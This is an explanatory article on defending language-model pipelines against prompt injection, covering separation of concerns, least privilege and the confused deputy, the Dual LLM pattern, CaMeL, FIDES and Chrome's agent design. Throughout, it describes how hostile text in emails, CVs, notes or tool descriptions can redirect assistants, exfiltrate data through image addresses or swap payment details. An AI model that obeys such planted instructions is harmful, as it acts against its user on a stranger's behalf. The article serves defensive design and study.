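# Separation of concerns as a defence against adversarial influence in language-model pipelines

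## What separation of concerns means in a language-model pipeline

A large language model is a program that takes text and produces a likely continuation. On its own it can only write, so developers connect it to other software, such as a search engine, an inbox or a bank's payment service. Many of the resulting systems are *pipelines*, in which several model calls and ordinary programs pass results to one another to complete a task. A *component* is a part of a pipeline with its own input, job and permissions. The model that a component runs on is its *backbone*, and several components may share one.

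Separation of concerns means dividing a system so that each part deals with one matter and needs little information about the rest. Software engineers have valued it for half a century because it makes programs easier to write, change and understand. More recently, people who build and study language-model pipelines have proposed it as a defence against adversarial influence. If one component reads email and another moves money, an attacker should find it harder to move money by sending a hostile email. Whether this works depends on what the designer has separated from what, which the phrase "separation of concerns" does not specify.

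Suppose a user asks an assistant to find an invoice in the inbox and pay it. The assistant has three components. A reader searches the inbox and extracts the payee, the account number and the amount, a planner sets the steps, and an executor sends the payment. The developer wrote the instructions for all three components and the user wrote the request, but a stranger may have written the email. The email is *untrusted content*, text that someone other than the user or developer may have written, and the assistant has to read it to pay the invoice.

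### One stream of tokens

A model receives its instructions and its material through the same channel. The surrounding software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email into a single text, cuts that text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) builds a formal argument on this step. The word "pay" has the same embedding whether the user or a stranger typed it, and nothing in the embedding records who wrote it. The next layers mix the tokens by computing, at each position, a weighted sum over other positions in the text. The model has to give the email some weight to find the amount due, and any weight brings the email into the computation that decides whether to refuse a request or call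 a tool.

How badly does this blur the line between the two kinds of text? Imagine an observer who sees one internal representation and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with even odds beforehand. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Any overlap means some error. For raw embeddings the overlap is obvious, since instructions and emails both contain words like "the" and "should". For deeper layers, where the model has had a chance to mark each token by its surroundings, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. A well-trained model might push the distributions far apart, and at a TV of 0.98 the observer errs only 1 percent of the time. So the argument rules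 out a guarantee. It doesn't tell us how often a given model will fail.

The result is also limited because the property that the three researchers show to be unattainable would not be nearly enough to make an invoice assistant safe. The property requires a model's decisions about tools and refusals to depend only on what untrusted text means, never on how someone has encoded it. A model that obeyed every order in every email, whatever the spelling, would satisfy it.

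In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reaches a similar view without the mathematics. The article is for security staff who already know about SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a website form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database engine never interprets that text as an instruction. A prompt has no such separation to enforce, because "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark the data sections, or train a model to prioritise instructions over instruction-like text in the data. David C regards these measures as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that lacks it, and thinks they make attacks harder but should not be the only safeguard.

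*Indirect prompt injection* exploits this weakness by hiding instructions in untrusted content that the system reads while working. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) described the attack and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat, among other systems. The attacker needs no access to the application and only has to plant text where the application is likely to pick it up. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) cites a real incident, EchoLeak, in which a poisoned email caused sensitive data to leave a system without any direct interaction with the user. The same paper criticises many evaluations for starting with the hostile text already in front of the model, which skips the question of whether an ordinary query would retrieve it. Retrieval is a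 low hurdle in the case of the invoice assistant, since the reader is searching for emails that look like invoices.

*Misuse* is a different problem, in which the user makes the harmful request, for example by asking the assistant to draft fraudulent invoices. Separating the user's words from a stranger's email does not help here. The literature does not always distinguish the two problems. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) explicitly uses "prompt injection" for both attacks by the end user and attacks through third-party data. It also mentions a case that fits neither category neatly, in which an innocent user copies text from an attacker's website and pastes it into the request, so that the hostile text arrives with the user's authority.

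### Two older ideas about dividing a system

The phrase "separation of concerns" comes from *On the role of scientific thought* (1974), by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. He was writing about how people think, not about defending against attackers. One can study whether a program is correct on one day and whether it is efficient on another, but nothing is gained by tackling both at once. He called this separation, "even if not perfectly possible", the only technique he knew for ordering one's thoughts effectively. One of his examples is a program's specification, which splits the job of satisfying a need into stating the properties that would satisfy it and building something guaranteed to have them. In another essay, Dijkstra asked how separated concerns combine again. That question is the difficult one for pipelines, because the reader component's output still has to go to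 another part of the system.

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, had already asked how to divide a program into modules. His example was a small program that takes lines of text, generates every rotation of each line, and prints them all in alphabetical order. One version had a module for each processing step (input, rotation, sorting and output) and a controller to run them in sequence. In the other, each module hid a design decision from the rest, such as how the computer stores the lines. Changing the storage method meant changing every module in the first version but only one in the second. Parnas called the criterion behind the second version "information hiding". In his subjective judgement, it also made a program easier to understand one module at a time.

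The invoice assistant follows the first scheme. Its components correspond to the steps of reading, planning and paying, and Parnas considered it almost always a mistake to start from this kind of flowchart division. A designer who took his advice would first decide what information to hide from each component. For security, the obvious choice is to hide the text of the email from the planner, which doesn't need it.

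He also warns in the paper that the two versions of his program might be identical once assembled into running code, because the modules exist for the people who write and maintain the program. An attacker interacts only with the running system, so this kind of modularity may be good engineering and still do nothing to stop an attack.

Some current work still has that older purpose. Xi (2026), in *Persona—Execution Separation*, applies Parnas's principle to separate an assistant's persona (its instructions, tone and self-presentation) from the actions that an organisation must audit, so that staff can rewrite the persona without re-checking those actions. In a check with five configurations, changes to the persona triggered no re-validation on the execution side. Xi contrasts this aim with defence against attack. The result is evidence about separation, but it is of little use to someone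 worried about hostile email.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Computer security also separates the parts of a system, and it keeps them separate while the system runs. Since the 1970s its textbook rule has been *least privilege*, which means giving every program and user only the permissions the job requires, so that an error or a break-in does limited damage. A companion rule is that the system must check every access to every object against the requester's authority. Under these rules, the invoice reader should have no banking credentials, and something other than the reader should enforce that.

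Least privilege has a well-known gap, and Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the incident that gave it its name. A company called Tymshare sold time on a shared computer. Its compiler, the program that translates users' code, collected usage statistics, so the staff gave it permission to write files in its own home directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

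The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the staff who installed it, and Hardy's diagnosis was that it had "no way to keep them apart". Limiting the compiler's permission to the one statistics file it needed would have helped only partly, because a user could still have named that file as the destination for debugging output. His remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorises its use. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it, and cannot give one he doesn't have. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later formally defined what it takes for a program to be free of such attacks, and related this definition to information-flow integrity, the requirement that untrusted inputs not influence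 trusted results.

An assistant that can pay bills and reads strangers' mail is in the compiler's position, because it acts with the user's authority over a bank account while reading text from people who have no such authority. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, arguing that the classical flaw has a fix and this one does not. The model may also be more vulnerable than the compiler was. The harm at Tymshare came through a file name, which the compiler used only as a file name, whereas an email can contain both data and an instruction in the same sentence, and the model may act on both. David C passes on advice from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's information should drop to that party's privileges, so an assistant reading a stranger's email should be able to do no more than the stranger could.

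### Role, context and authority

Engineers who say that they have separated a pipeline may have done any of three things.

With *role separation*, the developer uses prompts to give components different jobs. For example, one prompt describes a careful reader of invoices and another describes a planner. This does not necessarily limit what each component sees or may do, and every component might receive the full email and hold the key to the bank account. The boundary between roles is only text in the token stream. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practices that create no hard security boundary, and a prompt that assigns a role seems no more secure.

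*Context separation* limits which text each component can read. The planner receives the user's request but never the email, because ordinary code assembles each component's input and can leave the email out. The weak point is the reader's output. A free-form summary can carry a sentence from the attacker to the planner, but very little can get through if the reader can return only a number.

*Authority separation* limits which actions each component can cause, and ordinary code enforces the limit. The reader has no tools, and a *reference monitor* stands between the executor and the bank. The monitor is code that checks every action against a policy before the action takes effect. The policy stays the same even if a model is confused, which is why Pant and colleagues explicitly exempt systems in which an external policy engine decides on tool use. Their theorem is about decisions that come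 out of the shared token stream. An exempt system can still be unsafe if its policy is too loose.

A system can have any combination of the three. If a single model reads everything but code permits payments only to known suppliers, the system has only authority separation. If a planner never sees the email but its executor may send anything to anyone, the system has context separation with few limits on authority. Designs often combine them. The Dual LLM pattern, for example, pairs a planning model that has tools with a reading model that has none.

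*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety improves when boundaries are explicit and the structure of the system enforces them. The survey considers this one idea, though different papers call it virtualisation, privilege separation, typed interfaces or design-level defence. It sorts the field by where isolation first fails, using five boundaries: between user and agent (a model that acts through tools), agent and tool, agent and execution, agent and agent, and system and environment. In this scheme, the hostile invoice belongs mainly to the agent–tool boundary, where a system treats content returned by a tool as a trusted instruction. The survey also warns that collaboration between agents is not automatically a safeguard and can amplify a compromise. An experiment in which a reference monitor blocks an attack is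 evidence about separating authority, but it doesn't support a system whose five agents differ only in their job descriptions, even though both are called separation.

### Two emails

In one attack on the invoice assistant, the email contains an invoice and a hidden order to forward other mail from the inbox to an outside address. If the attack works, the assistant does something the user never asked for. This is *control influence*, in which untrusted content changes which actions the system takes or the order in which it takes them.

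The other email is an invoice from a familiar supplier. It contains no instructions, but its account number belongs to the thief. The reader extracts the number correctly, the planner's steps run in the planned order, and the executor pays the wrong person. This is *data influence*, in which untrusted content changes the values or judgements that a planned action uses.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a defence that protects an assistant's choice of actions but not the content of the email it sends. The assistant has to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Before it opens the calendar, it commits to two actions, reading the calendar and emailing that one address. Hostile text in a calendar entry can't add a third action or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email in any way.

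Data influence sometimes gives an attacker less room. The same paper describes an agent that searches a folder for invoices and sends them to the accounts department. A separate model examines each file and may answer only yes or no, so a malicious file can at most get itself counted as an invoice, which the attacker could have managed by supplying a real one. Paying a bill is harder to restrict in this way, because if the email is the only source for the account number, the attacker chooses it. The executor is then like Hardy's compiler with its permissions trimmed, since the one power it needs for the job is the one the attacker wants to use. A human clerk might fall for the same email, and the remedy in both cases is to check the number against a record that the sender can't edit.

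The distinction between the two kinds of influence can also depend on the plan. If the planner writes "pay only if the invoice is overdue", a false date in the email determines whether the system makes a payment. The email supplies only a value, but the branch lets that value change which actions the system takes.

### Measuring the protection

Studies of these defences mostly report two numbers. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, and *benign task success* is the share of ordinary tasks the system completes correctly when it is not under attack. Both are needed to judge a defence, because an assistant that refuses to open email has an attack success rate of zero but can't do ordinary tasks such as paying emailed invoices.

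Each study defines the attacker's goal for itself, and the definition can determine the result. Suppose a pipeline is tested on equal numbers of emails that try to make it forward messages and emails that give a false account number for a payment. It blocks every forwarding attempt but pays every false account. A study that counts only unauthorised actions would report an attack success rate of 0 percent. One that also counts money sent to the wrong account would report 50 percent.

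It also matters whether the attacker knows the defence. Many tests replay a fixed set of hostile texts written before the defence existed. An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker designs or optimises with knowledge of the defence. It's a fairer test of any defence meant for use, since attackers can rephrase and try again. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack, and recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early sign. Even simple repetition greatly improves an attacker's chances. If each hostile email has an independent 2 percent chance of success, an attacker who sends a hundred has about an 87 percent chance of getting through at least once.

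## The case for separation enforced outside the model

One defence against an attacker who can keep trying is to stop relying on the model's resistance. Its proponents assume that a model that reads hostile text may obey it, and they design the rest of the system to limit the harm when it does. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, meaning one with harmful effects on the system or its environment. Only ordinary code can enforce a rule that strict, because a program that compares an account number with a list gives the same result however persuasive the email is.

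The case for enforcing separation outside the model rests largely on the weaknesses of the alternatives. Developers could train the model to ignore instructions in data, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think current language models are unlikely to support reliable guarantees for general-purpose agents. They point to computer vision, where inputs designed to fool a model remain an open problem after more than a decade of research. Adding a second model to look for attacks makes the attacker's task harder but not impossible, because the attacker must fool both models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls a 99 percent detection rate a failing grade in application security, since attackers will look for the 1 percent of attacks that get through. Asking the user to approve every action is also weak protection, because people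 who approve things all day stop reading them.

This reasoning is strongest where attacks take little effort to attempt and a single success can do serious harm. A filter that catches most attacks is still worth having, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend sandboxes and confirmations for every agent. But they argue that none of these measures lets a designer guarantee that an attack will fail.

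### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a system with two models and ordinary software that he calls the *controller*. The *privileged model* takes the user's request, plans the work and can call tools, and it should never read untrusted content. The *quarantined model* reads the untrusted content and has no tools. Willison assumes that this model could go rogue at any moment. The controller runs the tools, passes material between the two models and handles interaction with the user.

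His example is a user who asks for a summary of the latest email. The controller passes the request to the privileged model, which outputs a command to fetch the email and store it as VAR1. Once the controller has done this, the privileged model outputs a command to summarise VAR1, having seen only the name and not the email's text. The controller replaces the name with the text, sends it to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and notifies the privileged model that the summary is ready. The privileged model then writes a reply containing the name VAR2, which the controller replaces with the summary when it displays the reply.

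At the end of this exchange, the privileged model has seen the user's request and two names, but neither the email nor the summary. Withholding the summary matters as much as withholding the email, because hostile text can lead the quarantined model to repeat the hostile instruction, either exactly or in modified form. Under Willison's rule, the privileged model must not read the quarantined model's output even after other models have processed it. A pipeline in which a reader without tools writes a summary for a planner with tools therefore doesn't meet the strict pattern, although it also has two models and keeps the tools away from the reader.

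The one exception is a quarantined model that sorts text into fixed categories. The controller can verify that its output is exactly one of those categories and pass it on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues extend this to other outputs that code can check, such as numbers.

The pattern combines context separation with authority separation, and the controller enforces both. The controller also has to check what is displayed to the user. If a summary includes an image hosted on an attacker's server, and the image's web address contains some of the user's private data, displaying the image sends that data to the attacker, even though the privileged model has called no suspicious tool. Willison would therefore restrict links and images to approved sites.

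He also describes his solution as "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would waste all the effort. Users also still read the quarantined model's text, which might persuade them to copy private data onto a hostile website.

### Six ways to restrict an agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include the Dual LLM pattern among six designs that limit what an agent can do to make it more resistant to prompt injection.

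| Pattern | What it forbids | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model turns a request into one or more actions from a fixed list and may not see their results. | Work that requires a model to look at data, such as finding files by what they contain |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads untrusted content, and nothing it reads later may change the list. | Tasks in which the result of one action determines what the next should be |
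| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, so one document can't affect the handling of another. | Tasks that don't divide into independent documents with short, checkable answers |
| Dual LLM | The planning model may not read untrusted content and refers to it only by name. | Tasks in which the planner must read the content to know what to do |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program first, and untrusted content may not alter it. | Tasks for which the model can't write the program in advance |
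| Context-minimisation | The model that writes the reply may not see the user's original prompt. | Replies that depend on details found only in that prompt |

The patterns overlap a good deal. Map-reduce is a special case of the Dual LLM pattern. Code-then-execute is the most extreme form of that pattern, and it also generalises plan-then-execute by replacing a list of actions with a program. Context-minimisation differs from the others because it deals with hostile text in the user's own prompt. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add text designed to get a huge discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database query, then deletes the customer's words so that the added text is not in its context when it writes the quote.

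How much usefulness a pattern sacrifices depends on the application. According to the paper, which covers ten applications, an email and calendar assistant loses little, since the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. A database analyst loses more. Under plan-then-execute, it can run a query and chart the result, but it can't use the result to decide that the question needs another query. A coding assistant loses still more. In the paper's safest design for it, a quarantined model converts third-party documentation into a rigid description of the available functions, with method names limited to perhaps 30 characters. This conversion probably removes injected instructions, but it also removes explanations and worked examples.

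A restriction can also be too weak for the tools it governs. One of the ten applications, an assistant that finds and organises files, could commit in advance to using only the commands for finding and moving files. Hostile text in a file could still direct it to find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive. Fixing the list of tools protects little if each tool can do many things, so the arguments passed to each tool need to be restricted as well.

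The paper analyses these case studies as designs and does not report attacks on running versions. Its recommendations are correspondingly cautious. It advises developers to build agents for particular applications and to combine patterns, and it considers a secure general-purpose agent unachievable for now.

### CaMeL and the invoice

Willison learned of a gap in the Dual LLM pattern from researchers at Google DeepMind. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address is in the meeting notes, so the quarantined model extracts it. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there without seeing the address. The assistant takes only the actions the user asked for, but the attacker has changed the data they use.

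*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposed a system called CaMeL to close the gap. As Willison explains it, the privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and turns the request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter then runs the program step by step and tracks which values it derived from which others.

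Each value has a *provenance label*, a tag that stays with the value and records where it came from. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe CaMeL's labels as recording both the sources of a value and the people who may read it. CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they don't authorise anything by themselves. Ordinary code checks a value's label before it lets a tool use the value.

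Suppose the user tells the invoice assistant to pay the latest bill from a supplier called Harlow Paper. The privileged model might write this plan:

```
email   = search_inbox("latest invoice from Harlow Paper")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model("Extract account number and amount", email)
send_payment(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

On the first line, the interpreter runs the search and labels the result as coming from an outside sender. On the second, it gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the account number and amount the model returns. Both inherit the email's label because they derive from the email. Before carrying out the third line, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that receives the requested tool, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. The interpreter and its policies together act as a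 reference monitor.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward other mail, the instruction may well corrupt the quarantined model's output. But the plan contains no forwarding step, and that output cannot add one.

The email with the thief's account number is harder to stop because it fits the plan, so the defence depends on the payment policy. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a strict policy, which forbids a transfer if either the recipient or the amount derives from untrusted content. It would block this transfer because the account number came from the email.

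The policy also blocks payment to Harlow Paper. A provenance label records where an account number came from, not whether it is correct, so the policy treats Harlow's real account and the thief's account alike. The bill can be paid only if someone relaxes the rule or finds a better source for the number. The interpreter could ask the user to approve the account, as it does in Willison's example of an unfamiliar email recipient, or the plan could take the number from the company's own supplier records. The lookup works well if the user has named Harlow Paper in the request. If the assistant has to learn the supplier's name from the email, the sender chooses which record the assistant looks up, and a cautious labelling scheme would mark the result as untrusted too.

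The amount is harder to protect because it normally comes from the bill. A designer may decide to accept it from the email, perhaps up to some limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) uses the standard term *endorsement* for a decision to let less trusted data influence a protected choice. The equivalent for secrets is *declassification*, the authorised release of restricted data. Every endorsement is a deliberate gap in the defence, so a system with carelessly chosen endorsements could pay an attacker even if its interpreter had no flaws.

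CaMeL's designers acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain the policies, and that frequent requests for approval wear people down. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, is nervous about any scheme that makes end users think about security policies.

The guarantee about actions is firmer, though limited. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls it *control-flow integrity* and defines it as confining execution to a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can't add a branch to the plan, but it may still affect which branch is taken. For example, if the plan is to pay only overdue invoices, a false date could determine whether an invoice is paid. The guarantee also leaves side channels open, so an observer might infer private data from the system's visible behaviour.

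*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) raises a more practical objection to the choice of Python. CaMeL's designers chose it because language models write it well, but its types can change while a program runs and errors can change the order of execution, which makes it difficult to prove in advance where information will flow. The paper proposes a purpose-built language for plans instead. That would make the interpreter easier to trust, but the privileged model would have to write in a language with far fewer examples to learn from.

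The split also helps privacy. Planning requires a capable model, but extracting an account number doesn't, so the quarantined model could be a small one on the user's own machine. A company that hosted the privileged model would then see the request but not the email.

### FIDES and the hidden value

CaMeL fixes the plan before the system reads anything. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the planner choose each action after the previous one has finished. Because the planner sees results as it goes, FIDES has to control what they reveal.

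It does this with two kinds of label. An *integrity* label marks information as trusted or untrusted. A *confidentiality* label can list the people who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of information, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. One untrusted ingredient makes the whole result untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, the readers of a text that draws on both are

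{Ann, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}

Before each tool call, a policy engine written in ordinary code checks the labels. One basic policy allows a consequential action only if the planner's decision to take it and all its arguments are trusted. Another allows the agent to send information only to people with permission to read it. The second policy on its own doesn't prevent an injection, since hostile text could still make the agent send something, but it limits what can leak. A designer can also set different requirements for different arguments. For example, FIDES can require a message to have a trusted recipient while accepting a body that draws on a web search.

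Under these rules alone, an ordinary agent would soon become useless. The planner's context (everything it has read so far) also has a label, and a single email from a stranger would change that label to untrusted. Every action the planner proposed afterwards would inherit the label, and the policy engine would block the consequential ones.

FIDES avoids this by hiding information selectively. When a tool returns a result, the system compares the label of each part with the label of the context. It stores any part that would make the context's label more restrictive in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. Everything else stays visible. For example, an email's timestamp might be trusted because the mail system generated it. The Dual LLM pattern would hide the whole email, but FIDES could show the planner the timestamp and replace only the subject and body with variable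 names.

The planner may look inside a variable in two ways. It can open the variable fully, in which case the context takes on the variable's label and the policy engine may refuse later actions. Or it can put a question to a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. The software then forces the quarantined model's output to fit that form, such as yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. FIDES adds the form to the label, ranked by how much information it can carry:

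yes/no ⊑ fixed list ⊑ free text

Here "⊑" means "no less restricted than". A policy can then allow a consequential action that depends on an untrusted yes or no, but refuse one that depends on untrusted free text. In the first case, the attacker can influence the planner's decision through only a single bit.

Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a user who wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The agent stores the emails in a variable and has the quarantined model answer yes or no. If the planner reads a yes, it has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. A hostile email can cause an event to appear and determine its details, as an ordinary meeting request could, but it can't make the planner send a message to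 someone.

This departs from the strictest form of the Dual LLM pattern, since the planner reads some output from the quarantined model. It generalises Willison's exception for fixed categories. Its advantage over a plan written in advance is that the planner can revise the plan after each answer.

The evidence for FIDES covers less than the full design. Costa and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. No attack that they judged genuine succeeded with the policy engine on, whereas 21 did with it off, which suggests that the defence depends on the engine. But they left the restricted answers out of the test because most of the tasks didn't need them, so the results provide little evidence about the most distinctive way that FIDES reveals hidden values. They also marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted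 it, and a company labelling its own data would have no such guide.

### Successors and deployments

Several systems from 2026 address particular limits of these designs. CaMeL checks each tool call only when the plan reaches it, so a long plan may run for some time before it hits a forbidden step. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before anyone cuts a computer off from the network. If the plan omits the approval, CaMeL detects this only after all the preceding analysis is done. Their extension, CaMeLoT, translates the plan into a map of its possible states and uses a program called a model checker to search every path for a violation. If it finds one, the privileged model receives a description of the failing path and repairs the plan. No tool has run at this stage, so the description can't contain anything from a hostile email. However, the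 map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

A run-time check is also badly suited to rules about what must eventually happen. For example, a security team may require the agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. No single tool call violates that rule, but CaMeLoT can express it as a condition on the whole plan.

Other work extends the approach to multiple agents or requests. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* sets out a version of CaMeL's guarantee for multi-agent systems, in which code enforces the security policy on tool calls across the whole system. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes one such design, multi-CaMeL, which sends trusted instructions through one channel and data from tools through another, so that the data never enters the receiving planner's instructions. *SPA* (2026) applies control based on an initial plan to agents that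 persist across queries.

*APPA* (2026) describes Prudentia, a successor to FIDES. Prudentia shows the planner the labels and policies, so the planner can look for a route that the policy engine will allow and choose between endorsing untrusted data and asking a person. This should reduce unnecessary refusals, but it gives a model some control over exceptions, which earlier designs left to code and people. APPA's own system opens an isolated branch when an ordinary single agent needs one, so developers don't have to build a permanently divided system.

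*PACE* (2026) addresses a weak assumption in CaMeL and FIDES, that the tool descriptions the planner reads can be trusted. It is for deployments in which attackers may have written some of those descriptions. The privileged model then reads untrusted content before it has planned anything, and keeping emails away from it doesn't prevent this.

Microsoft has taken the approach furthest towards general use. In May 2026 it released FIDES as part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). FIDES attaches integrity and confidentiality labels to content and carries them through tool calls automatically. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes for other products, including a coding assistant. In one attack scenario, a stranger posts an issue in a public code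 repository asking for information from a private one. A confidentiality policy suits this case well because everyone can read a comment on a public issue, but only a few people may read the private code. The release makes FIDES available to developers, but it does not show how many have adopted it or how well they write their policies.

Google's Chrome browser uses a design loosely related to the Dual LLM pattern. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a planner that reads web pages and chooses actions based on what it finds, which makes it inherently vulnerable to injection. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal and can veto it. The critic sees only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so hostile text can't reach it directly. Parker names the Dual LLM pattern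 and CaMeL as partial inspirations, but Chrome reverses their arrangement by letting the model that reads hostile text choose actions, which the Dual LLM pattern forbids.

The veto is therefore a model's judgement and not a fixed rule, although Chrome adds some checks in ordinary code. One restricts web addresses that the planner generates to known public ones, so that it can't hide private data in an address. Another asks the user before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks. Chrome's design also separates the sites an agent may only read from those where it may also click and type, but the first version tracks only the second group. Chrome is good evidence that the idea has influenced a very widely used product, but it doesn't test the strict pattern.

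### When the plan depends on what the system reads

Users often want an agent to look at something and then decide what to do. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call these context-dependent tasks and centre their objection to many existing defences on them. Their examples include following a configuration file and choosing between two actions based on what the agent finds. They argue that the main benchmarks concentrate on tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full. A defence that keeps the planner from seeing its surroundings loses little on such a benchmark, so its score overstates how useful it would be in practice. They built their own benchmark, AgentPI, around five kinds of context-dependent task.

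To estimate how common these tasks are, Costa and colleagues sorted the 97 tasks in AgentDojo by whether the same sequence of tool calls and the same response would work whatever the data contained. By their count, the planner has to observe data in only 5 percent of the office tasks and 10 percent of the travel tasks, but in 44 percent of the banking tasks and 43 percent of the messaging tasks. The objection is therefore weak for a calendar assistant but serious for one that handles money, where people most want the protection. If Wang and colleagues are right about benchmarks, real work may contain more such tasks than these figures suggest.

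This objection can be partly answered. If the designer can foresee the alternatives, the plan can include a branch for each, or a quarantined model can pick from a fixed list and the planner can continue from there. This is enough for an agent that must decide whether an email calls for a meeting, an out-of-office reply or forwarding. Labels help in other cases. If only the user can edit a to-do list, it can be labelled as trusted, and the planner may read it and act on it freely.

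Hiding content can also lead the planner to guess, a subtler problem that these answers don't solve. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the planner the amounts and dates, which had trusted labels, but hid the description of one large payment. The planner decided that this payment looked suspicious and changed the password without opening the description. The task succeeded and the agent broke no policy, but the planner might have recognised the payment as the rent if it had read the description.

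The hardest cases are tasks in which the user wants the agent to follow someone else's instructions. In many of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent must read a file and do what it requires. FIDES blocked most of the actions that such tasks need, such as scheduling a payment, and Costa and colleagues count these as intended failures. A coding assistant that follows an installation guide from the web faces the same problem. A yes-or-no answer can't convey the guide's steps, and nobody can list them in advance because the assistant reads the guide to find out what they are.

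Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that loss and tell developers to build narrower agents. *Agent libOS* (2026) instead describes a system that controls agents through labels and permissions without requiring a trusted plan. This lets an agent change course as it reads, so the paper doesn't claim that the system stops untrusted data from redirecting the agent's actions. A user who wants an agent to follow the installation guide likewise has to accept that the guide's author will choose the commands and that the reference monitor can only limit what those commands can do.

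## The case for single-purpose reasoning components

The designs in the last section limit what a system may do, but they leave most of the reasoning to one planner. If the planner writes a bad plan that breaks no policy, CaMeL's interpreter will run it. Other researchers want to divide the reasoning too, giving each component one small job that a person can describe. They expect the resulting system to be safer and easier to understand.

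A component that only decides whether a bill matches an order doesn't need the supplier's covering letter, and text it never receives can't mislead it directly. It also has to pass its answer to the next component in a message that a person or a program can check. Developers can test the component on its own and replace it if it does badly.

Most of the people who developed this view worried that a powerful AI system might pursue goals its developers never intended, and they wanted people to be able to see and correct its reasoning. They were not thinking about hostile email, so their arguments bear more directly on inspecting a system's reasoning than on defending it against attack.

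### Factored cognition

The non-profit research group Ought studied whether people or machines could solve hard problems by combining small contributions from workers "who don't know the big picture". Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. If every copy can delegate to 100 more, two levels of delegation give you 10,100 assistants. Ought wanted to know what such a tree of workers could and could not achieve.

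In Ought's software, each worker received a question in a separate workspace and could take notes, reply, or ask sub-questions that went to other workers. Only questions and answers passed between workspaces. Each worker's thoughts stayed private during the few minutes they worked, but workers could not build up a hidden understanding over the whole process. They could pass on large documents as pointers without opening them. The privileged model in Willison's Dual LLM pattern similarly handles an email as VAR1 without opening it, though Ought introduced pointers because a whole book won't fit into a question.

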